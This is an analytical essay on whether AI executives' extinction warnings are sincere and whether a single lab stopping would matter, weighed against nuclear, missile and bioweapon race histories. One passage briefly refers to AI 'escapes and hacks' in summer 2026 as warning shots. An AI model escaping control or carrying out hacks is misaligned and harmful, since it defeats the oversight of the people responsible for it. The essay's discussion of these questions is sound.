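A single event can fit both accounts. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause, for example, might show that the pledge had always been decoupled from the company's work, or it might be an early setback for a norm that was still developing. Patterns across several builders and several years are more useful for telling the accounts apart, especially once precautions have become expensive.

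| | If warnings build norms | If warnings replace norms |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | They become more specific, and a company that breaks one has to justify itself and loses standing or recruits | They multiply but stay vague, and companies revise the costly ones without much penalty |
| Laws | Builders who have warned support rules that would cost them something, or find their own words used against them when they don't | Legislators accept promises in place of laws, and builders support rules that require only what they already do |
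| Conduct | Delays and cancelled releases become more common, even at companies that gave no warning | Release dates and safety budgets stay much the same after warnings, and incidents that once stopped work no longer do |

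## Do the builders believe their own warnings?

Warnings might strengthen safety norms even if all of them were insincere, because critics can hold an executive to a warning he never meant. Sincerity still matters, because when caution requires sacrifice, a frightened builder should behave differently from one who is only advertising. We have to infer sincerity from what builders said before they had anything to sell, which of them warn, what they say in private and what they do, by asking how likely this evidence would be if they were insincere.

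### Before there was a product

Sam Altman published his first warning ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, while he was running Y Combinator. In a second post, he wrote that superhuman AI could also do great good, but that this was "not the default case", and he asked the US government to regulate the technology. Under his proposal, companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, and past a certain point the companies might have to work on computers cut off from any network. He thanked Dario Amodei, now his main rival, for reading drafts.

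Altman had no AI model to advertise at the time, though fear of AI could still help him raise money. Three months after the first post, he was pitching an AI project to Elon Musk, who was already worried about AI and went on to put $38 million into OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. That June, Altman said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). He was already planning an AI venture by then, so the February posts are better evidence of what he believed.

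DeepMind's founders were worried even earlier. Shane Legg started the company with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. In an interview the next year, he ranked AI as his number-one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He guessed that the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He also feared that companies and governments might start an arms race if they secretly panicked.

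Legg told TIME in 2023 that he often raised the risks with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, said that her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future. Talk like this could put off a young company's recruits and damage a researcher's reputation, so a founder who didn't believe it would have had reason to avoid the subject.

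### Which executives warn

If fear of extinction sells AI, the executives with the most to sell should spread it the most. In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete in December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely compared this prediction with their public statements. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could lead to human extinction. Among the current heads of the largest technology companies, only Musk had explicitly said so. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI developers train on, compared AI to a microwave oven.

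Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. According to a book that Lovely cites, he had invited Musk to a meeting two years earlier to try to get him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want legislators to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. So the founder of at least one very large company expected the warnings to be bad for business.

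However, these companies sell different things. A start-up whose only product is its most capable model may gain from making that model sound formidable. Nvidia sells chips to almost everybody and would lose from anything that slowed its customers. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and could leave the warnings to Altman.

Lovely also found that the warnings softened as the companies grew. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think we were "all going to go extinct", and his 2024 essay on the coming age of AI named no danger except upheaval in the labour market. In October 2024 Amodei published a 14,000-word essay about how well things could go, partly to answer his reputation as a doomer. Lovely blamed pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, though he allowed that the executives might have changed their minds. If the warnings were mainly advertising, they should have grown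 stronger as the companies had more to sell. A cynic could reply that fear had attracted donors and idealistic researchers, and that reassurance was more useful once the companies had customers and regulators to please.

But the warnings grew stronger again in 2026, when the companies were larger than ever. In July Hassabis called for a US watchdog that could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, and described recent AI-driven cyber risks as "warning shots" (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). Commercial growth can't easily explain why the warnings softened and then grew stronger. That summer's escapes and hacks are a simpler explanation for the stronger warnings.

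By September the executives had divided along much the same line Lovely had drawn. In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Huamani (2026) set out their positions on a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg rejected it, arguing that every lab already had the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely at its own pace. Huang thought market forces were enough and wanted no new laws. Altman, Musk and Hassabis sided with Amodei. Nadella had moved to a middle position, welcoming "deliberate pacing" but objecting to control by "a handful of entities".

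The executives' histories explain this split better than company size, which fits poorly because Hassabis's laboratory belongs to Google. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all helped to found laboratories to build very advanced AI and had talked about its dangers for years, while Zuckerberg and Huang made their fortunes from something else. That suggests the warnings are sincere, but commercial position explains the split nearly as well. A slowdown suits companies at the front more than one trying to catch up, as Meta was, and it would cost Nvidia sales. Musk fits this explanation poorly, because he supported the slowdown even though xAI was also behind.

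### What they say in private

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). If the warnings were a performance, we would expect executives to sound calmer in private than in public. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

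About a year before his article, an employee at one of the leading companies had similarly told Lovely that the concern was usually genuine. The employee had discussed the subject with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings".

Coxon's warning cost him money. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and said that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he had accused that company of recklessness too. His accusation was also narrower than many readers assumed. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed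 out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to that pressure, not fake.

Marks's remark about seniority is only an impression, but it fits the July 2026 petition for slower AI development, whose signatories, according to Lichtenberg, included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Senior staff may be more worried because they see more, or a company founded by worried people may tend to promote those who share their worries. Senior staff probably own the most shares, so Coxon's account of their fear is better evidence than their own.

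Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public many messages that the founders had written only for one another. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news" (Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*). He may have been exaggerating to motivate his colleagues, but he wasn't selling anything to the public.

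In these emails, though, the founders often feared one another. Musk feared that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, Brockman and Sutskever feared the same of Musk, and Altman had wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. This danger is somewhat different from the one in the 2023 extinction statement. Someone who fears AI in the wrong hands can be entirely sincere and still very much want to build it.

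The founders also thought about money. In September 2017 Brockman asked himself in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had cherry-picked the notes, which read very differently in context. At worst, the note shows that Brockman wanted to be rich, which isn't evidence that he was unafraid of AI.

### Musk and the pause letter

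Musk's conduct in 2023 looks insincere at first. The open letter he signed that March asked for a six-month pause only on models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest (Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023)). On 9 March, weeks before he signed, he had registered a company, X.AI, in Nevada and listed himself as its sole director, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. He had also reportedly bought thousands of processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter (eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*).

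Someone trying to catch up with OpenAI would have had good reason to sign the letter even if he didn't believe its warnings. OpenAI would have had to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4 for six months. The pause would barely have restricted Musk, who had no comparable model. He could have spent the six months hiring, buying chips and training up to GPT-4's level.

A sincere signatory could have done the same. Suppose Musk most wanted everyone to stop, but would rather build AI himself than leave it to others. He would then sign the letter and prepare a company in case it failed. He gave roughly this explanation that July, when he said that he would press pause on superintelligence if he could, but that it didn't seem realistic, so he would "grow an AI in a good way" (NBC San Diego). A month earlier he had admitted, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Mollman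 (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). If he expected the letter to fail, he gave up nothing by signing it, whatever he believed.

Musk's silence about X.AI counts against him a little. He could have announced the company and promised it would observe the pause too. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him in court in 2026 why he hadn't disclosed the company, Musk said he had signed "just an open, non-binding letter" (TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). He also conceded under oath that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that xAI has that risk (Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*).

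Savitt implied that Musk's safety concerns sharpened whenever someone else "had the wheel", as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) put it. This is a hostile lawyer's theory, but it probably fits Musk's emails and conduct better than either simple story. A man who fears AI he doesn't control would sincerely want both to see his rivals pause and to catch up with them.

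The trial did not settle the matter. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers that their client was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks, then instructed both sides to leave AI's dangers to humanity out of the case (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). The jury sided with OpenAI in May.

### A frightened builder can still be wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, are impatient with the question of motives. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the danger is the same whether or not talking about it is profitable, and that people have to study AI, not AI executives, to find out whether a superhuman AI would be safe. They also accuse some of those executives of being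 two-faced, and note that Altman did not mention the threat to humanity's existence when he addressed Congress in 2023. They say they warned Altman and Musk, before the two founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger.

The builders are right about the danger, but outsiders still have to decide how far to trust insiders who have seen models that nobody else has. The warnings that are easiest to believe are not the most informative. Legg in 2011 and Altman in early 2015 had little to gain by frightening people, but they were reasoning from theory because they had no powerful models to study. Today's executives have far better evidence, but they also have far more money at stake.

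Sincere insiders have also been wrong. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away (*Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). Colleagues can also spread such errors to each other. Lichtenberg described information cascades, in which people see many others endorse a belief and copy them instead of relying on their own judgement. He was explaining the public's reaction to Coxon, but the same could happen inside a lab, where a hundred worried employees may hold far fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

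Builders can also be too confident. Legg told TIME in 2023 that there was a 70 per cent chance that he and others would have worked out how to make powerful AI behave as intended by 2028. Three years later Evan Hubinger, who works on that problem at Anthropic, said that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve it for superintelligence. If Legg was too hopeful, his sincerity did not make what he was building any safer.

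Even a builder who is right about the danger may act on it only when the reduction in risk justifies the cost. Suppose an executive honestly puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, and a six-month delay would cost the company $5 billion. If every lab delayed and the risk fell to 8 per cent, the delay would be worthwhile for anyone who valued avoiding catastrophe at more than $250 billion. If the company delayed alone and the risk fell only to 9.999 per cent, the threshold would be $500 trillion, or about four years of the world's economic output. The executive is equally frightened in both cases, but would probably agree to the joint delay and refuse the lone one. Someone with no fear would also refuse to delay alone, so the refusal is very weak evidence of what either of them believes.

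## Was there a rival, and would one builder's stopping have mattered?

A builder who refuses to stop alone is assuming that a rival is working on the same thing and would continue even if the builder stopped. Builders can rarely check either assumption at the time, but historians sometimes can after wars end and archives open. For several twentieth-century weapons, we now know roughly what the other side was doing.

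### The German bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. He changed course after chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could split. In August 1939 he helped draft a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. Einstein (1939), who signed it, noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that a senior German official's son was attached to a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American experiments. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, many physicists believed that Germany might be up to two years ahead.

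They had good grounds for worry. Germany started a uranium project in September 1939, and the historian Mark Walker judges that it was comparable to the American one until the summer of 1942. But in late 1941 the German army decided that the research could not affect the outcome of the war, and handed it to a civilian agency. In June 1942 the project's leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, told a military delegation of his doubts about a bomb, and Germany abandoned the idea, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), the AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield gives three reasons for this decision: the physicists expected to need three or four years, the war economy needed the materials and workers elsewhere, and Heisenberg could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't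 set fire to the atmosphere.

Germany spent about 10 million marks on uranium research during the war and 2 billion on the V-2 rocket. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) used American costs and timetables to estimate that a few plutonium bombs might just have been possible if Germany had begun a determined project by about mid-1940. In their view, German physicists never worked out how a bomb would function, so the bomb programme "was never started". Walker gives the physicists more credit for effort, but agrees that the German state never attempted the industrial work a bomb required.

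Heisenberg kept his funding with much the same argument that had launched the American project. He told political leaders that the Americans were probably working on nuclear weapons, so Germany had to continue its research.

### After the rival had gone

The Allies could have learned the truth about Germany's bomb work sooner, because some of the evidence was in published papers. German scientists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, including some by people whom any serious bomb project would have needed. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Britain, read the journals for the first few years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer told a Manhattan Project security officer about a German paper that suggested its authors were far behind, but warned that it might be a deliberate deception. A Soviet physicist,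 Georgy Flerov, used the same method to detect the American project. In 1942 he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

Papers could not settle whether Germany had a crash programme, though. Suppose, with invented figures, that a physicist in 1942 thought there was a 50 per cent chance that it did. Suppose also that leading German physicists had a 90 per cent chance of publishing ordinary papers if there was no programme, and a 20 per cent chance if there was one and they wanted to hide it. Seeing the papers should have lowered the physicist's estimate to 18 per cent. Few people who feared that Hitler might be the only man with atomic bombs would have stopped building at 18 per cent.

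Better evidence followed. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reports that British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. It says they seem to have made little effort to alert the Americans, who did not accept what they were told. An American mission called Alsos later searched liberated Europe for traces of German atomic work. By November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and "was not likely to have one in a reasonable time", as quoted in the museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

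Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs. He asked to leave when he heard that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat (1985) wrote that he had joined only to prevent a Nazi victory. He had been shocked that March when General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat told an interviewer for the National Security Archive that he stayed for some months after that because he could not be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut.

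No other scientist is known to have left for that reason. Rotblat thought most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the work. Among those with scruples, the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Security officers also kept his departure from becoming an example to others. They produced a thick dossier accusing him of spying, conceded that it was worthless, and still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. He had to say he was worried about his wife in Poland.

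Rotblat showed restraint by leaving, but his departure didn't delay the bomb. The project's workforce had peaked at about 125,000 that summer, and Los Alamos tested a bomb in July 1945. Popp and colleagues say the project continued partly because it had become too expensive to abandon, and the United States was still fighting Japan. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, also describes a gradual shift in the project's purpose, from building a deterrent against Germany to building a weapon to use first.

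If the whole Manhattan Project had stopped at the end of 1944, Germany could not have overtaken it. The Soviet Union might eventually have built a bomb, but its 1949 bomb relied heavily on secrets stolen from the project, so stopping the American work would have slowed the Soviet work too. Belfield thinks the American effort may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. That is speculative, because the physics was not secret and several governments wanted a bomb. One reader objected that Belfield was judging the scientists with hindsight, since a German bomb was a real possibility when they began. Belfield agreed that they were arguably right to start. Competition is a much weaker explanation for why most of them continued after November 1944, when they no longer had a German rival.

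### The hydrogen bomb

American intelligence had been right about Germany by 1944 but then underestimated the Soviet Union. According to the historian Vince Houghton, officials thought the Soviet Union would probably not have an atomic bomb before 1953. It tested its first on 29 August 1949. Two months later the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon they called the "Super".

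The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, explained that a hydrogen bomb would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and a designer could keep adding more, so only the difficulty of delivering the weapon limited the size of the explosion. The committee gave a concerted effort to develop the bomb a better than even chance of success within five years. All eight members present opposed developing it.

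They disagreed about what to promise. Oppenheimer and five others, including James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the Super, and hoped that the American example would place "some limitations on the totality of war". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. Both groups argued that the United States did not need a Super to deter a Soviet one, because its stock of atomic bombs was already large enough for retaliation. None of them proposed disarming, and the same report recommended work on more atomic bombs for battlefield use.

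Fermi and Rabi proposed a pledge that needed no inspectors. Nobody could be confident that a hydrogen bomb worked without exploding one, and they thought other countries would probably detect the explosion. A country that broke the pledge could do calculations in secret, but it would probably be caught when it tested the weapon.

The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* records that the commissioners told President Truman they could not resolve the question among themselves. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. Officials who were there said he asked whether the Russians could build one, heard that they could, and decided within minutes.

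| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| June 1948 | Low-priority research, under way since the war | Physicists begin to study whether a hydrogen bomb is feasible |
| January–February 1950 | Truman orders work to continue | The government orders development, with a target date of 1954 |
| November 1952 | First full hydrogen explosion, about 10 megatons | |
| August 1953 | | Test of a smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb, about 0.4 megatons |
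| November 1955 | | First test of a design like the American one, about 1.6 megatons |

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did most to build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government already understood what the weapon could do and would have treated an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness. The early dates support him, since his group joined the Soviet study in June 1948, a year and a half before Truman's decision, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*.

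McGeorge Bundy, former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, took the other side in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He pointed out that neither government had asked the other whether there was an alternative, and believed they might have missed a great opportunity for arms control. Some of the dates support his view. The Soviet government's formal order to develop the bomb, described in Physics Today, came a few weeks after Truman's public announcement. Stalin died in March 1953, before the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb of any kind, so if he had rejected an offer, it could still have been open to his successors.

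Sakharov may well have been right about Stalin, but whether asking was pointless also depends on how much a refusal would have endangered the United States. The first American test came 33 months after Truman's decision. If the United States had held back until the Soviet test of August 1953 and then taken just as long, it would have had a hydrogen bomb around May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union tested the equivalent. In the meantime, it would have had well over a thousand atomic bombs. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee's advice had been basically correct. He also thought Soviet designers had learned from the American explosion of 1952 that there was a better way to build the bomb, in which case American restraint would have slowed them down.

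Truman could not have known these dates, but the committee had told him that the United States could safely wait. He asked only whether the Russians could build the bomb, not how much it would matter if they could. Oppenheimer later supported the work partly because the design was "technically sweet." But he did so largely because he thought the Soviets would inevitably succeed, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*.

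### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American analysts became convinced that the Soviet Union was racing ahead in intercontinental missiles, which could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Secret estimates led him to expect several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. He worked seventy hours a week on preventing a surprise attack. He and a colleague did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect from it.

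This was strong evidence of sincere fear, but the fear was unfounded. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had contributed to the earlier overestimate by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The numbers troubled Ellsberg less than the implication that the Soviet Union could have built far more missiles when they would have given it an advantage, and had chosen not to. The belief that Soviet leaders were bent on conquest had justified his work, but it no longer fitted the facts.

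The correction changed very little. Officials classified the new estimate above Top Secret, so most people who had worried about the gap went on worrying for some months. The United States kept building missiles even after its leaders knew the truth, and by 1967 it had deployed 1,000 of one type. Belfield thinks the scare may have brought the build-up of such missiles forward by about five years. A few years earlier, American analysts had also predicted hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviet Union had only 30 of its new M-4 bombers.

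One reader pointed out that Belfield had chosen two cases that supported his argument and barely discussed cases where governments underestimated a rival, such as the first Soviet atomic bomb. Belfield agreed. He said he was offering a cautionary tale rather than a claim about how often such races are mistaken, and that he would like somebody to count. He advised making sure that a race exists before joining it. That is sensible, but checking carries its own risk if the rival turns out to be real and close, because teams in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues usually take less care when they know each other's position.

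### A rival that cheated

Biological weapons provide the best evidence that a builder who stops can't rely on a rival to stop too. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks without waiting for anyone else. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned these weapons worldwide. The Soviet government then secretly built what Belfield calls the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the real cause in 1992.

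Belfield counts this as another mistaken race, because Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat and must be ahead in genetics. The United States had in fact stopped, but the convention had no inspections that might have changed Soviet minds. He also thought that the weapons makers had become powerful enough to protect their own programme. One country's decision to stop may therefore not be enough to end a race.

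American restraint failed to produce Soviet restraint, but it is hard to say what the United States lost by holding back. Its nuclear weapons could still deter an attack, as the General Advisory Committee had argued in the case of the Super, and a larger American programme would have confirmed Soviet suspicions. An AI company in Anthropic's position has nothing similar to fall back on. If it stopped and its rivals didn't, it would soon lose its customers, its staff and most of its influence over them.

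### How close are the rivals in AI?

AI companies know they have rivals because the rivals' products are on the market. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its competitors took about a year to match it. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released one of similar ability four months later. By the end of 2026 Anthropic's best public models had a narrow lead over OpenAI's, and the best Chinese models were a few months behind.

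Public models give only a rough idea of the gaps, because the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released. Their real lead over one another and over China could be larger or smaller than it looks. A lead in released models also doesn't necessarily give a company the same amount of time for precautions.

If one company stopped alone, the time gained would depend on how far behind its followers were and how much they relied on copying it. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If a follower is L months behind and a fraction c of its progress comes from copying the leader, it will take about L/(1 − c) months to reach the leader's present level after the leader stops. With invented figures, a follower six months behind that gets half its progress from copying would take a year, while one that is a month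 behind and gets a fifth from copying would take about five weeks. The first follower to catch up determines how much time the world gains. By this reckoning, Anthropic would gain the world only weeks by stopping alone, as it claims. If all the American companies stopped together, the gain could be much larger, because the Chinese companies are further behind and would have less to copy.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) thought it "far from clear" that China's government was racing to build superintelligence. They saw neither the secrecy nor the strict control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and behavior did not clearly suggest that it wanted to get there first. The United States had not consistently behaved as though it were in a race either, since it had allowed the chipmaker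 Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Public behaviour is limited evidence of what a government is doing, as the Soviet biological programme showed. Belfield suggested watching for signs that would be harder to fake, such as leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, large purchases of computing power and unexplained government spending. A Chinese company could also overtake an American one because it wanted the customers, even if its government had not decided to race. American builders who cite China often combine commercial competition with a race between governments, but a treaty would address only a race that governments control.

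### How talk of a race can start one

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Cambridge researchers who study AI's effects on society, separated three dangers: talk of a race, an actual race, and somebody winning it. They argued that the talk could do harm even if nobody was racing. It makes safety look like a delay that a country can't risk, and makes cooperation with the other side look naive. It also gives the other side a reason to start racing.

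Suppose each of two governments will start a crash programme if it thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that the other has one. Neither has one, and each puts the chance at 40 per cent. Officials in the first government then start to talk about winning the AI race, perhaps only to get a budget approved. If a government with a crash programme would talk like that 80 per cent of the time, and one without a programme 40 per cent of the time, the second government should raise its estimate to 57 per cent. The second government then starts a programme, the first finds out and starts one too, and each can point to the other as proof that it was right.

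In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's later judgement that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. Some of these actors probably believe the story, as Ellsberg believed in the missile gap. Others have an interest in lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues warned that, whatever the promoters' motives, China might feel compelled to race if the story took hold.

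Warnings about a weapon can lead others to build it, just as boasts can. One reader of Belfield's essay gave the example of Japan's biological weapons programme, which killed large numbers of people in China before and during the Second World War. Japanese officers supposedly started it after reading Western arguments for banning germ warfare, because they assumed the countries writing about the danger already had the weapons.

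## What followed the atomic scientists' warnings

The scientists who warned of a nuclear arms race in 1945 were eminent, understood the weapon better than anyone else, and turned out to be right. But the first treaty that did much to restrict the nuclear powers' testing took effect 18 years later, when the United States had about 28,000 warheads. By then fallout had alarmed the public and the superpowers had nearly gone to war over Cuba, so it is hard to tell how much the scientists' warnings contributed to it.

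### Two appeals before Hiroshima

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory sent the government a secret report on what the bomb would do to world politics. James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, chaired the group, which included Leo Szilard. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not stay ahead for long, because physicists in other countries knew the basic science and the Soviet Union would almost certainly find uranium on its own territory. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to catch up. The first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima.

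The committee recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then offer to renounce the weapon if everyone accepted controls. Few governments would trust that offer after a surprise attack on a Japanese city. Franck and his colleagues left open using the bomb against Japan later, if the United Nations and the American public approved, and they did not propose to stop building bombs. They advised the government to keep the weapon hidden for longer if it thought an agreement unlikely, so that it could extend its lead before the arms race began.

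Five days later, four senior scientists who advised the government disagreed: Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. They wrote in *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They did recommend telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, but President Truman only mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin.

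Szilard tried again on 17 July, the day after the first atomic test, with a petition that 69 colleagues also signed. He had at first opposed any use of the bomb, but he toned the petition down over several drafts. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities.

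Truman never saw the petition. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), it passed slowly up the chain of command to General Groves, who held it until August, and an assistant to the Secretary of War then filed it as secret. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it, arguing that scientists should not apply political pressure. Groves had also learned from a poll that only 15 per cent of the Chicago scientists wanted the most effective military use of the bomb, while 46 per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan and a new chance to surrender. According to Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition*, somebody turned these results into a claim that 87 per cent favoured some sort of military use.

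Nine days after the petition, the Allies published surrender terms, which Japan did not accept. This only partly met Szilard's condition, because the terms were not very detailed and did not mention the atomic bomb. The petition cannot have prompted the terms, because it had not yet left the Manhattan Project. Neither appeal delayed the bombing, and because both were secret, the scientists could not ask the public for support.

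Their position in the project may help explain why they spoke up. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) pointed out that the Chicago laboratory had finished its main task, which gave its scientists more time for second thoughts than their colleagues at Los Alamos had. They also had less work left to give up, but signing the petition still carried a risk. After the war, officials kept lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and few of them continued in weapons work. Some could not get security clearance, while others objected to the work.

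### A victory in Washington

Once the bomb was public, the scientists could campaign openly. In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson Bill, which would have given the military a large role in controlling atomic energy. A House committee planned one day of hearings but added a second after scientists protested. About thirty scientists went to Washington that autumn to lobby, brief journalists and speak in public. They supported a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon, and in August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

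The campaign probably changed the law. The War Department and senior scientists such as Oppenheimer supported the May-Johnson Bill, and it was moving quickly until the junior scientists objected. Many liberals also opposed military control, but without the junior scientists the bill might have passed before anyone else had organised against it.

The Act put a civilian commission in charge of the weapons programme but did not limit what the programme could build. It also created "Restricted Data", a new category of secret information, according to the Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List*. Over the next two decades, the commission produced tens of thousands of warheads.

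The successful campaign for civilian control also took scientists' attention away from international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) cites the historian Barton Bernstein's judgement that in 1946 American scientists put far more thought into civilian control than into the government's plans for international control. The campaign also divided scientists who might otherwise have worked together on those plans.

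### The plan to give up the bomb

The idea of international control was older than the bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiations. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". A version of the idea became American policy less than two years later.

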